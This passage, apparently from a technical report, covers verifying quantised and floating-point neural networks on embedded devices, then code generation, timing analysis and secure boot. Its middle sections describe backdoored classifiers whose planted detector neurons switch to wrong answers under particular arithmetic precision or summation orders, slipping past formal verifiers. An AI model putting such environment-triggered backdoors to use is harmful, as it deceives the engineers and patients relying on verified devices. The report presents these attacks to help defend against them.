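A quantised value is an integer q that stands for the real number s(q − z). The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. To quantise a real number r, the device computes r/s + z and rounds it to an integer. A result outside the available range saturates at the nearest end.

Suppose the incubator stores air temperatures as integers from 0 to 255, with a scale of 0.2 °C and a zero point of 50. It can then represent temperatures from −10 to 41 °C. A reading of 22.07 °C gives 160.35, which rounds to 160, the integer for 22.0 °C. A reading of 45 °C gives 275, which saturates at 255, so the network receives 41 °C.

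Huang and colleagues describe how PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running networks, computes one quantised layer:

1. It subtracts the zero points from the stored weights and inputs and multiplies the results in pairs.
2. It adds up the products in an accumulator, a register much wider than 8 bits.
3. It multiplies the sum by s_w·s_x/s_y, where the three scales belong to the weights, the inputs and the outputs. This converts the sum into output steps. It then adds the layer's constant and the zero point of the output.
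4. It rounds the result to an integer and applies saturation.
5. It replaces anything below the output's zero point with the zero point, which is the integer version of the ReLU.

The accumulator must be wide enough for the largest possible sum. Adding n products of k-bit numbers takes at most 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*). For 8-bit numbers and a 784-pixel image, that is 27 bits, so a 32-bit accumulator cannot overflow.

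### The worked example in integers

The previous section proved that the network

f = ReLU(0.85·x₁ + x₂) − 0.9·ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂)

never gives a negative output when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the device stores the weights in steps of 0.25, 0.85 becomes 0.75 and 0.9 becomes 1. The output at (1, 0) is then 0.75 − 1 · 1 = −0.25, and the property is false.

Much finer steps of 1/128 round 0.85 to 109/128 and 0.9 to 115/128. The output is then about 0.044·x₁ + 1.898·x₂ when the second ReLU is active and 0.852·x₁ + x₂ when it is inactive. All the coefficients are positive, so the property still holds after the weights are rounded.

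The device also rounds the values between the layers. Let q₁ and q₂ be integers from 0 to 128 that stand for x₁ = q₁/128 and x₂ = q₂/128. The device computes

h₁ = round((109·q₁ + 128·q₂)/128),

h₂ = max(0, round((115·q₁ − 128·q₂)/128)),

output = round((128·h₁ − 115·h₂)/128).

The weight 128 is one too large for a signed 8-bit integer, but saturating it to 127 would not remove the problem below. For q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 0, the first hidden value is 436/128 = 3.41, which rounds down to 3. The second is 460/128 = 3.59, which rounds up to 4. The output is (384 − 460)/128 = −0.59, which rounds to −1 and represents −1/128. The property is therefore false for the device, although it is true for both the original network and the network with rounded weights.

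This is the only counterexample among the 16,641 possible inputs. Testing all of them takes 17 seconds at a millisecond per run. Testing 1,000 random inputs would miss the counterexample about 94% of the time.

The proof over the real numbers does not carry over to the device because it treated the output as the linear function 0.044·x₁ + 1.898·x₂. On the device, each hidden value changes in steps, and near (4, 0) the errors in the two hidden values have opposite signs. The output's sign also depends on the rounding rule. A device that always rounds down gives the correct sign for q₁ = 4 but negative outputs for q₁ = 7, 8 and 9.

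Engineers can sometimes still use a real-number proof if they leave a margin for rounding errors. In this network, each rounding in the hidden layer shifts a value by at most half a step, and together these shifts change the output by at most 0.95 steps. The final rounding adds at most another half step. The output is a whole number of steps, so it can never fall below −1 step. If the incubator can tolerate an error of 1/128, the engineers don't need an integer verifier. In a deep network, however, the errors pass through many more weights and may require a larger margin than the network has.

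If a limit in the specification falls between two steps, the engineers should include every integer that a covered reading can round to. Otherwise, the proof will omit some of the readings it was supposed to cover.

### Sums in any order

Reordering a floating-point sum can change its result, as in the example in the first section. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so a compiler can reorder the sum, or a neural accelerator can split it among parallel circuits, without changing the result.

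This guarantee depends on the accumulator's width. If an 8-bit accumulator saturates at 127, then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Engineers can use the formula from Henzinger and colleagues to rule this out before they start the proof.

Verifiers can use the same freedom to reorder additions. Computing a sum of 784 products from left to right takes a chain of 783 additions, each depending on the one before. Adding the products in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the longest chain to 10. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, used this rearrangement to make their verifier practical.

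### Exact methods

A one-bit network is the simplest case. Every weight and intermediate value is either +1 or −1, so a neuron only has to count how many inputs agree with their weights. With three inputs, let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third input agrees. At least two agree exactly when

(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c)

is true. The whole network becomes a logical formula, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula, can look for a counterexample. Henzinger and colleagues report that this has worked for networks of a reasonable size, but one-bit networks are uncommon in practice. Nor does using a single bit make verification easy: Huang and colleagues cite evidence that methods for one-bit networks have scaled worse than those for real-valued ones.

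For networks with more bits, Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT solver for bit vectors, which represents each integer as a row of bits and models every addition, multiplication and shift exactly. They tested an 890-neuron classifier for handwritten digits, counting its 784 inputs as neurons, at 6 to 10 bits. When they encoded the sums as chains, the solver ran out of time on every problem above 6 bits. With the paired sums, it found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes.

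Henzinger and colleagues made this approach much faster by computing interval bounds first. The bounds show which branches of the ReLU and the saturation can never occur, and how many bits each variable needs. Their encoding also reuses multiplications, for example by shifting 3x one bit to get 6x. They tested the method on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, allowing every pixel to change by a few brightness levels. The table compares their method with the older encoding, using the same SAT solver for both.

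| Largest change per pixel | Older encoding | With the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% settled | 100% settled |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for the settled problems fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Most of the gain came from deleting impossible branches. Without that step, the improved method settled 23% of all problems instead of 81%.

Integer linear programming (ILP) is MILP in which all variables are whole numbers. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each possible output of a neuron its own variable, which is either 0 or 1. In the worked example, one variable would mean "h₁ is 3", and when it equals 1, the constraints would require the value before rounding to lie between 2.5 and 3.5. A 6-bit neuron needs up to 64 such variables, but interval bounds usually eliminate many of them.

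Henzinger and colleagues had expected linear programming to be extremely inefficient on staircases. Even so, QVIP was about a hundred times faster than their bit-vector method on the problems that both could settle. With a change of 4 levels and two hours per problem, it settled all 97 problems on one of their networks, while the bit-vector method settled 54.6%. (The two papers disagree about this network's layers: Zhang and colleagues list one hidden layer, Henzinger and colleagues two.)

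Huang and colleagues' tool EQV uses a more compact encoding of rounding. If t is the value before rounding and h is a whole number, the constraints h − t ≤ 0.5 and t − h < 0.5 leave only one possible value for h. EQV combines this encoding with linear bounds and a search for counterexamples. The search follows the slope of the output, but rounding makes that slope zero almost everywhere. EQV therefore keeps the rounded values but calculates slopes as if there had been no rounding.

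The next table shows how the two ILP tools did on handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 4 levels.

| Tool | Units in the hidden layers | Bits | Settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIP | 100 | 6 | 87 of 99 | 128 s |
| QVIP | 64 and 32 | 6 | 12 of 49 | 974 s |
| QVIP | 64 and 32 | 8 | 47 of 47 | 0.45 s |
| EQV | 100 | 8 | 100 of 100 | 1 s |
| EQV | 512 and 512 | 8 | 85 of 100 | 76 s, including timeouts |

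The tools ran on different computers and different networks, and EQV had only five minutes per problem, so the table does not rank them. It does show roughly how large a network exact methods could handle by 2023. EQV's largest network has about 670,000 parameters, roughly 17 times as many as the keyword spotter in MLPerf Tiny. But with a permitted change of 12 levels, EQV left 92% of the problems on that network unsolved, even with half an hour for each. Problems are usually hardest when the permitted change is close to the largest one the network can withstand, because smaller changes are easier to prove harmless and larger ones quickly produce a counterexample.

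Engineers can also verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's formula. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) started from C code and replaced each addition and multiplication with a function that models fixed-point arithmetic. The engineer writes the input set and the required output as statements in the code, and a software verifier searches for a violation. The method verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

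One of their examples is ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), which must be at least 2.7. At (0.749, 0.498) the exact value is 2.745, but with six bits after the binary point it falls to about 2.69, below the minimum. Truncating the two inputs to six bits is enough to cause this, whereas rounding them to the nearest multiple of 1/64 would give 2.75.

### More bits are not always safer

A property that holds with 6 bits may not hold with 8, as the worked example shows. The table gives the output at (1, 0) when only the weights are rounded.

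| Step | 0.85 becomes | 0.9 becomes | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 1/32 | 0.844 | 0.906 | 0.022 |
| 1/128 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.044 |

The property holds with steps of 1/2, fails with steps of 1/4 and holds again with steps of 1/8. A finer step reduces the largest possible rounding error, but it can increase the actual error in a particular weight. The result here depends on how the errors in two weights combine.

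Giacobbe and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this for robustness. They built a small network that an attacker can fool on one input when it keeps two bits after the binary point, but not when it keeps one or three. On another input, only the two-bit version is robust. They also found that Reluplex, which uses real arithmetic, gave wrong results for their quantised digit classifiers, more often at lower bit widths.

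Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their networks became more robust with more bits. The digit classifier withstood an average change of 5 levels at 4 bits and 9 levels at 6 bits. But they trained a separate network for each bit width and simulated the rounding during training, while Giacobbe and colleagues rounded networks after training. The averages also leave out the pictures that QVIP could not settle within two hours, which were 41 of 100 at 4 bits and 32 at 6 bits. The trend is therefore evidence about one way of training networks, but it does not guarantee that any particular network will be more robust with more bits.

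The two classifiers got 96.80% and 97.08% of the test pictures right, so accuracy tests would hardly have revealed the difference. A manufacturer that changes the number of bits, for instance to fit a cheaper chip, has to repeat the verification as well as the accuracy test.

The number of bits can affect other properties too. Giacobbe and colleagues examined a network that predicts students' mathematics grades and calculated the largest possible difference in predicted grade between two students who differ only in gender. The gap was already substantial and widened as they reduced the number of bits.

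### Whether integers make the problem harder in theory

Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete, while Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP, though nobody has proved it.

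The theorem covers a more general problem than verifying an 8-bit network on a microcontroller. The number of bits per value is part of the network's description and is written in binary, so a short description can require enormous integers. For example, 21 binary digits are enough to specify a width of 1,048,576 bits. The proof uses such integers to store an entire truth table in the output of one neuron. The specification can also apply logical operations to all the bits of an output at once, which the authors acknowledge goes beyond the linear inequalities that engineers normally use.

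If every value has 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of integers that can be checked by running the network once, so the problem is in NP, as it is for real numbers. Henzinger and colleagues note that the 3-SAT argument from the previous section also works for quantised networks, so the 8-bit problem is NP-complete. Their theorem therefore does little to explain the long running times on 8-bit networks, although they present it as part of the reason. The staircase probably matters more, because an 8-bit neuron can have 256 steps, while a ReLU over the real numbers has only two straight pieces.

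### Matching the rounding on the device

An exact verifier's results are exact only for the arithmetic it encodes, and published encodings differ. Giacobbe and colleagues discard the fraction before adding a neuron's constant, while Zhang and colleagues add the constant first and then round to the nearest integer. The formula in Giacobbe and colleagues' paper rounds towards zero, but the bit shift that implements it in their encoding rounds down, so −3.5 becomes −3 under the formula and −4 under the shift. If the neuron's constant is 4, its output is 1 under the formula and 0 under the encoding.

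All three bit-vector and ILP methods before EQV use power-of-two scales, so rescaling is a bit shift. PyTorch allows any scale, and Huang and colleagues say theirs is the first formal method to capture PyTorch's scheme precisely. Their encoding multiplies the sum by the exact rescaling factor.

A microcontroller without floating-point circuits can't do that multiplication directly, so it has to approximate the factor, typically by multiplying by an integer and then shifting. For a factor of 0.0123, it could multiply by 403 and divide by 32,768. If the sum is 12,236, the exact factor gives 150.503, which rounds to 151, while the approximation gives 150.485, which rounds to 150. A larger integer makes such disagreements rarer but does not rule them out. None of the encodings by Giacobbe, Henzinger, Zhang, Huang and their colleagues includes this step, so a proof from one of these tools does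 not automatically apply to a device that rescales in this way. Sena and colleagues' approach should be the easiest to adapt, because engineers could put the device's own rescaling function into the C code.

Engineers can also check the rescaling step separately. Rescaling takes one integer and returns another, and a 27-bit sum has about 134 million possible values. An ordinary computer can run the device's rescaling function on every value and compare the results with the verifier's model.

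## From the verified model to the code that runs

Unlike an integer network, a floating-point network can give different results when the device adds numbers in a different order. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so engineers who deploy such a network need to know how far its outputs can differ from those exact arithmetic would give. They also need to know whether the code generator and the compiler have preserved the properties they proved.

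### Sums that depend on order and precision

A 32-bit floating-point number (single precision) has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives a number halfway between two representable ones, and the usual rounding rule takes it back to 2²⁴. In single precision, therefore,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

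A 64-bit number (double precision) has 53 significant binary digits, so the same sum gives the correct answer, 1. In single precision, subtracting first also gives 1, as in the first section's example with 100,000,000. Trained networks rarely contain weights this large, but smaller rounding errors occur in almost every sum they compute.

### The ideal output and the deployed output

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output the device can produce. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards, but this guarantees only theoretical soundness. For the sum above, a verifier may correctly compute the ideal result as 1 while a single-precision device outputs 0.

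The researchers used this gap to attack a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a detector neuron whose inputs are always 1 and whose weights are 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, so its output shows whether the device computes in single or double precision. Other added neurons use that output to switch the classifier between normal behaviour and wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. A second version did the reverse.

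Three more detectors react to the order of additions. In the table, W is the number at which adding 1 is first lost to rounding, 2²⁴ in single precision. The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test pictures. A configuration passed if it certified none of these pictures as robust.

| Test | What the detector adds up | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | W, 1, −W | 10 of 10 |
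| Order1 | Four times W/4, then 1, then four times −W/4, with the whole series repeated 15 times | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 times 1/256, then W, then −W | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 times 1, then W, then −W | 10 of 10 |

In Order3, adding from left to right gives 512. If the device starts with W instead, it loses each 1 it adds and ends with 0. Very few orders have this effect, and none of the ten configurations covered them. According to the researchers, the four configurations that passed Order2 did so by luck, perhaps because their bounds were wider.

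They also ran the classifiers in eight environments, which combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten pictures. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the Order1 classifier got 0.11% of pictures right when given one at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time. None of the eight environments triggered Order3. The researchers argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use.

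The attack requires an attacker to choose the weights. It is also limited when the device always adds in one known order, because a verifier that computes its intervals in that order, with the same precision and rounding, is then practically sound.

There is no simple substitute for that knowledge. Adding from the largest number to the smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, so a verifier can't rely on this order for its lower bound. For the numbers W, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, this order gives W + 6, while starting with the small numbers gives W + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

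### Whether a microcontroller meets the condition

A microcontroller with one processor core and one thread meets half of the condition. Its sums are deterministic because it executes the same instructions in the same order on every run, but the engineers still have to find out that order.

Single-threaded processors commonly add numbers from left to right, but the experiments of Szász and colleagues show that this order is not safe to assume. On an ordinary processor, classifying one picture at a time, the Order1 classifier worked normally under Flux and failed under PyTorch. A library may keep four running totals and combine them at the end for speed. Some compiler options, such as GCC's -ffast-math, also let the compiler reorder floating-point sums.

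Another source of differences is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and rounds only once, at the end. In single precision, 4,097 × 4,097 − 16,785,408 gives 0 if the chip rounds the product first and 1 if it uses the fused instruction. C compilers can insert this instruction without any change to the source code.

For a small network, engineers can settle these questions by reading the machine code. This is harder with a neural accelerator, because its circuits fix the order of additions and the manufacturer may not document it. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations across different hardware, mentions a tool called FPRev that works out this order by experiment. An engineer could then give the order to the verifier.

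### Counterexamples that hold on one machine only

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 had the same problem without an attacker when some counterexamples failed on a second computer. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers had not noticed this in earlier years.

To check a counterexample, the VNN-COMP'25 organisers used the standard program onnxruntime to recompute the output from the input, instead of relying on the output the tool reported. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice between the strict and the tolerant ranking only swapped fifth and sixth place. However, excluding the unsound SobolBox, the organisers counted 7 incorrect results in the regular track without the tolerance of one millionth and 58 with it.

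Neither count is the true number of false proofs. Suppose the smallest possible output of a network is 0.0000005 and the property requires at least 0. The property is true, but with the tolerance, an input that produces this output counts as a counterexample. Without the tolerance, the check can miss a real violation because the computer running it rounds the output up. Engineers can avoid such borderline cases by proving a stricter property than they need, for instance that the output is at least 0.001, if they know that the rounding error cannot exceed this margin.

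### A proven limit on rounding errors

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calculates how large that difference has to be for one kind of robustness proof. The proof relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how sensitive the network is. If the input moves by a distance ε, the margin between the winning class and a rival changes by at most L·ε. The answer therefore stays the same for all inputs within ε if the margin m satisfies

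m > L·ε

for every rival class. This check takes milliseconds, but it assumes exact arithmetic. L is usually an overestimate, so one might expect the excess to absorb the rounding errors.

Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, who had formally verified the program itself. On three honestly trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. For changes of the size people normally study, an attack found no false certificate for any test picture. This is the best evidence here about honestly trained networks, although the search could have missed some cases.

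Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. On a real device, the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures. For 24 of these, he found a picture within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. On a classifier for colour photographs, the same change produced false certificates for 370 pictures, 7.9% of those certified.

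Murray's remedy is to subtract two error limits from the margin:

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m is the margin that the device computes. E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and ideal margins at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. We need both bounds because L applies only to the ideal network, so we have to convert from the computed margin to the ideal one at the original input, and back again at the other input. If m is 0.90, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the ideal check passes by 0.30. The new check also passes if E₁ + E₂ is 0.01, but fails if it is 0.40.

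The limits build up layer by layer. Each layer stretches the error it receives by a factor that depends on its weights, and then adds rounding errors of its own. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This limit holds for every order of additions, so the engineers do not need to know which one the device uses. With 784 inputs it is about 0.005% in single precision. In 16-bit floating point, where u is 2⁻¹¹, it is 47%, and Murray's method could not certify a single picture in that format.

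The next table shows the share of test cases that the method certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured differences to tighten the limits.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
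| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The networks for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass have the same architecture, so size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, and larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. The method also rejected all the false certificates Murray found.

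The proofs do not cover every device. They apply to fully connected layers with activation functions that introduce no rounding error, such as ReLU. They exclude sigmoid and tanh, which introduce rounding errors, as well as fused operators and hardware-specific routines. The smallest network had 216,000 parameters, or 864 KB in single precision, which is close to the limit for a microcontroller. Smaller networks usually have shorter sums and so smaller rounding errors.

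### Errors in the verifier itself

Some verifiers rely on solvers that round numbers. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues published a network designed to trigger the resulting errors. Szász and colleagues tested eight of their ten verifier configurations on it, and three of the eight missed the planted fault. All three use an optimisation solver or a similar refinement step.

One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers, such as networks that encode 3-SAT formulas or SoundnessBench problems with hidden counterexamples. Developers can then detect mistakes without a second verifier. But passing these tests does not guarantee that a verifier's proofs on other problems are correct.

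A proof certificate makes it possible to check an individual answer. The verifier writes down its reasoning, and a much smaller program confirms each step. A counterexample already works this way, since anyone can run the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists needs a longer record. For the two-input network from the earlier sections,

f = ReLU(0.85·x₁ + x₂) − 0.9·ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂),

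a certificate for f ≥ 0 would have two entries:

- if 0.9·x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then f = 0.85·x₁ + x₂;
- if 0.9·x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then f = 0.04·x₁ + 1.9·x₂.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs, then recalculates the four coefficients with exact fractions and confirms that none is negative. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the split or how many others it tried first. If a bug had turned 0.04 into 0.4, the recalculation would reveal it.

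The certificate grows with the number of cases, which can be enormous for a hard problem. Kaulen and colleagues cite three papers on producing such certificates and describe requiring them in the competition as a long-term goal. Today, a manufacturer that relies on a verifier's "proved" result usually has to trust the whole verifier program.

The third remedy is to prove the verifier correct. Tobler and colleagues did this for their certifier, which computes with exact fractions and takes tens of hours to prepare the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version takes 19.5 seconds because it does the heaviest calculations in double precision and tracks the errors. He proved the mathematics in Rocq, a program that checks proofs step by step, but his certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has proved correct.

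Murray developed the Rocq proofs with two AI assistants, Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, but a person still has to check that the definitions and assumptions describe the real problem. The proof of Tobler's certifier, for example, assumed exact arithmetic, so the certifier could be free of programming errors and still issue false certificates for a real device. Murray reports that he checked his own definitions and assumptions against the real problem.

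### From the model file to the binary

After training, a network is usually a file that lists its layers and weights. Someone has to turn that file into a program for the chip. The table lists the steps and the evidence engineers can currently get for each.

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model file to C code | The generator misreads a layer or introduces unexpected rounding | Tests on sample inputs |
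| C code against the specification | Rounding breaks a property that holds for the ideal network | Proofs for small networks |
| C code to machine code | The compiler has a bug or rearranges a sum | A proof if the compiler is verified, otherwise tests |
| Machine code on the device | A library or the chip computes something different | Tests on the device |
| Timing | The answer comes too late | A calculated limit, if the model of the chip is correct |

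*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that ONNX, the competition's standard file format, does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, so two correct programs for the same file can give different results. Writing the network out as C code removes much of this ambiguity. For the single unit from the first section, the code could be `fmaxf(0, 2*x1 - 3*x2 + 1)`, where C's rules put the subtraction before the addition. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a generator that writes out every multiplication, addition and maximum this way, with the weights as numbers in the code.

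ACETONE, from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, generates C code for neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems. According to Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, the generated code follows the operations in the network's description, and its outputs on sample data differ from the training software's by no more than the expected numerical error. The second claim rests on tests, which could miss a mistake that affects only unusual inputs.

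Engineers can also try to verify the generated C code directly, which would cover both the generator's mistakes and the rounding. The software-level study tested this approach on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs that range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight established software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

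These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, run with their standard competition settings. Most of the tools had improved considerably after the benchmark's first version appeared. Sena and colleagues did better with a method built for neural networks in fixed-point code. Even so, general-purpose verifiers are not yet dependable for checking floating-point networks.

The study also gives an example of a property that fails only in code. The function x/(|x| + 1), known as SoftSign, never falls as x rises. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, because the device rounds the denominator up. The device could therefore give a hotter bearing a lower wear estimate, even if the model was proved never to do so. For functions such as tanh, the result also depends on which math library the manufacturer uses.

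To test how often translation into C changes a verdict for an honestly trained network, the researchers took 208 problems for which competition tools had found counterexamples and ran these inputs through the C code. In 206 cases, at least one input still violated the property. In the other two, none of the 11 recorded counterexamples did. They could not run the same test on properties that the tools had proved, because a proof contains no single input to rerun.

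The code must then be compiled. CompCert, a C compiler also discussed in the section on security modules, has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. With a compiler without such a proof, engineers can turn off the options that reorder sums and then test the compiled code.

The usual test is to run the device and a reference program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For an integer network, the outputs should match exactly. For a floating-point network, engineers have to allow a small difference, which should be smaller than the margin in their proof. Proving that two programs always agree is much harder. The software-level study cites earlier work in which verifiers could not prove two methods of matrix multiplication equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

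These tests are most useful when they run on the device itself. Verifiers found nothing wrong with the backdoored classifiers of Szász and colleagues, but the classifiers got almost every picture wrong in the environment that triggered the backdoor. A short accuracy test in that environment would have exposed the fault, while the same test on a developer's computer might have missed it. An attacker could make the fault harder to find by designing the backdoor to require a particular input as well as the right environment.

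### Execution time

A network can give the correct answer too late. If an aircraft computer has 20 milliseconds to react, engineers need to know the network's worst-case execution time, the longest it can ever take. Measuring a thousand runs gives only the longest time among them, and another run could take longer. Static timing analysis calculates an upper limit from the machine code and a model of the processor, without running the program.

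Neural networks suit this method because the number of operations does not normally depend on the input. A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 32 units always performs 2,048 multiplications. If each multiplication, with its addition and memory access, takes at most 10 cycles, the sums take at most about 0.2 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The ReLUs add 32 simple comparisons with zero. Ordinary programs are harder to analyse because their loops may run longer on some inputs than on others.

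*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents Keras2C, which generates C code for this kind of analysis. ACETONE's developers use a timing tool called OTAWA. In both cases, the limit is valid only if the analysis models the processor correctly. A cache makes the processor harder to model because the same memory access can be fast on one run and slow on the next.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues have extended ACETONE to processors with several identical cores. They fix which core computes each layer, and when, before the device runs. Computing a layer on two cores is sometimes faster than sending the result from one to the other. In one of their examples, doing so lets the next layer start after one unit of time instead of two. Each layer's code is the same as in the single-core version, which should preserve the order of additions within the layer.

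However, the cores share memory and can delay each other when they use it at the same time. The researchers did not analyse these delays but added a safety margin to every calculated time. If the real delays exceed that margin, the network can miss its deadline even though the calculation contains no error.

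## How a hardware root of trust ties a device to the verified network

The proofs, tests and timing limits in the previous sections apply to the incubator only if it holds the same weights, scales, zero points and compiled program that were evaluated. A hardware root of trust lets the device check these files when it starts, and lets the hospital check them over a network.

Both checks use hashes and signatures. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody has found a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A microcontroller takes much longer to process a signature than a hash, so designers hash everything but use as few signatures as possible.

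### Secure boot

Secure boot begins with a program in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after production. A mistake in that program lasts as long as the chip, so designers keep it short.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for security chips. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, its hardware allows only the code in ROM to run.
2. The ROM code reads the header of the next program, which contains the program's location, its signatures and the public keys for checking them.
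3. It looks for those keys in the chip's one-time programmable memory, where the manufacturer stored its own. Without this step, an attacker could sign a program with a new key and supply the matching public key.
4. It hashes the program together with any restrictions in the header, such as the ID of the only device that may run it, and checks the signature against the hash.
5. If the signature is valid, it makes the program's memory executable and jumps to it.

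That second program checks the owner's bootloader in the same way, using the owner's keys. If the first signature check fails, the ROM code tries a second copy of the program, and if that fails too, the device does not start. An incubator that doesn't start can't keep a baby warm, so its maker would need a backup, such as a plain thermostat that works without the neural network.

A chip can save space by storing a hash of its keys instead of the keys. The ROM code in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, another open design, hashes the list of keys that arrives with the firmware and compares the result with a 384-bit hash stored in the chip's fuses. Fuses are tiny links that cannot be restored once the manufacturer burns them. Other fuses mark keys as revoked.

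A stolen signing key is still a serious problem. OpenTitan has room for four keys of each signature type, so the manufacturer can invalidate a stolen key in new chips and sign with another. According to OpenTitan, this does not protect chips made before the manufacturer discovered the theft.

An old release with a known fault still has a valid signature. Each release therefore has a security version number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept. Caliptra reserves 128 fuse bits for this minimum. Burning a fuse is irreversible, so an attacker can't lower it.

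OpenTitan guarantees these checks only up to the owner's bootloader. A neural network's weights are loaded later, so an incubator maker has to add the stages that check them.

### Measured boot and device identity

Secure boot stops unapproved software but does not show anyone else what the device has loaded. Measured boot keeps a record. Before starting a component, the boot code hashes it and adds the hash to a protected register R:

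R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)),

where ‖ joins two strings of bits. If the register starts at 0 and the device loads a bootloader B, inference code C and weights W, the final value is

R = H(H(H(0 ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(C)) ‖ H(W)).

Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes R. Once the boot code has locked the register against clearing, software can extend it but cannot set it to a chosen value. Malicious code that loads last can therefore add to the record but cannot remove itself. The register also stays the same size however many components the device loads.

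Such registers are a central part of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip common in laptops and servers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, has a simpler scheme for devices without one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), or DICE, starts from a random secret in each chip, the Unique Device Secret (UDS). After a reset, the DICE code hashes the first program and computes

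CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first program)).

The Compound Device Identifier (CDI) is the output of HMAC, a hash function with a secret key. Once the CDI is computed, the hardware blocks access to the UDS until the next reset, and the first program receives only the CDI. That program can repeat the procedure for the next stage, using the CDI as the key and the hash of the next program as the message.

If an attacker replaces the first program, the replacement receives a different CDI and cannot calculate the original. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI. This is useful if a fault in the old program leaked its CDI, which the Trusted Computing Group warns an attacker could use to impersonate the device. After the patch, the hospital can stop accepting the old identity.

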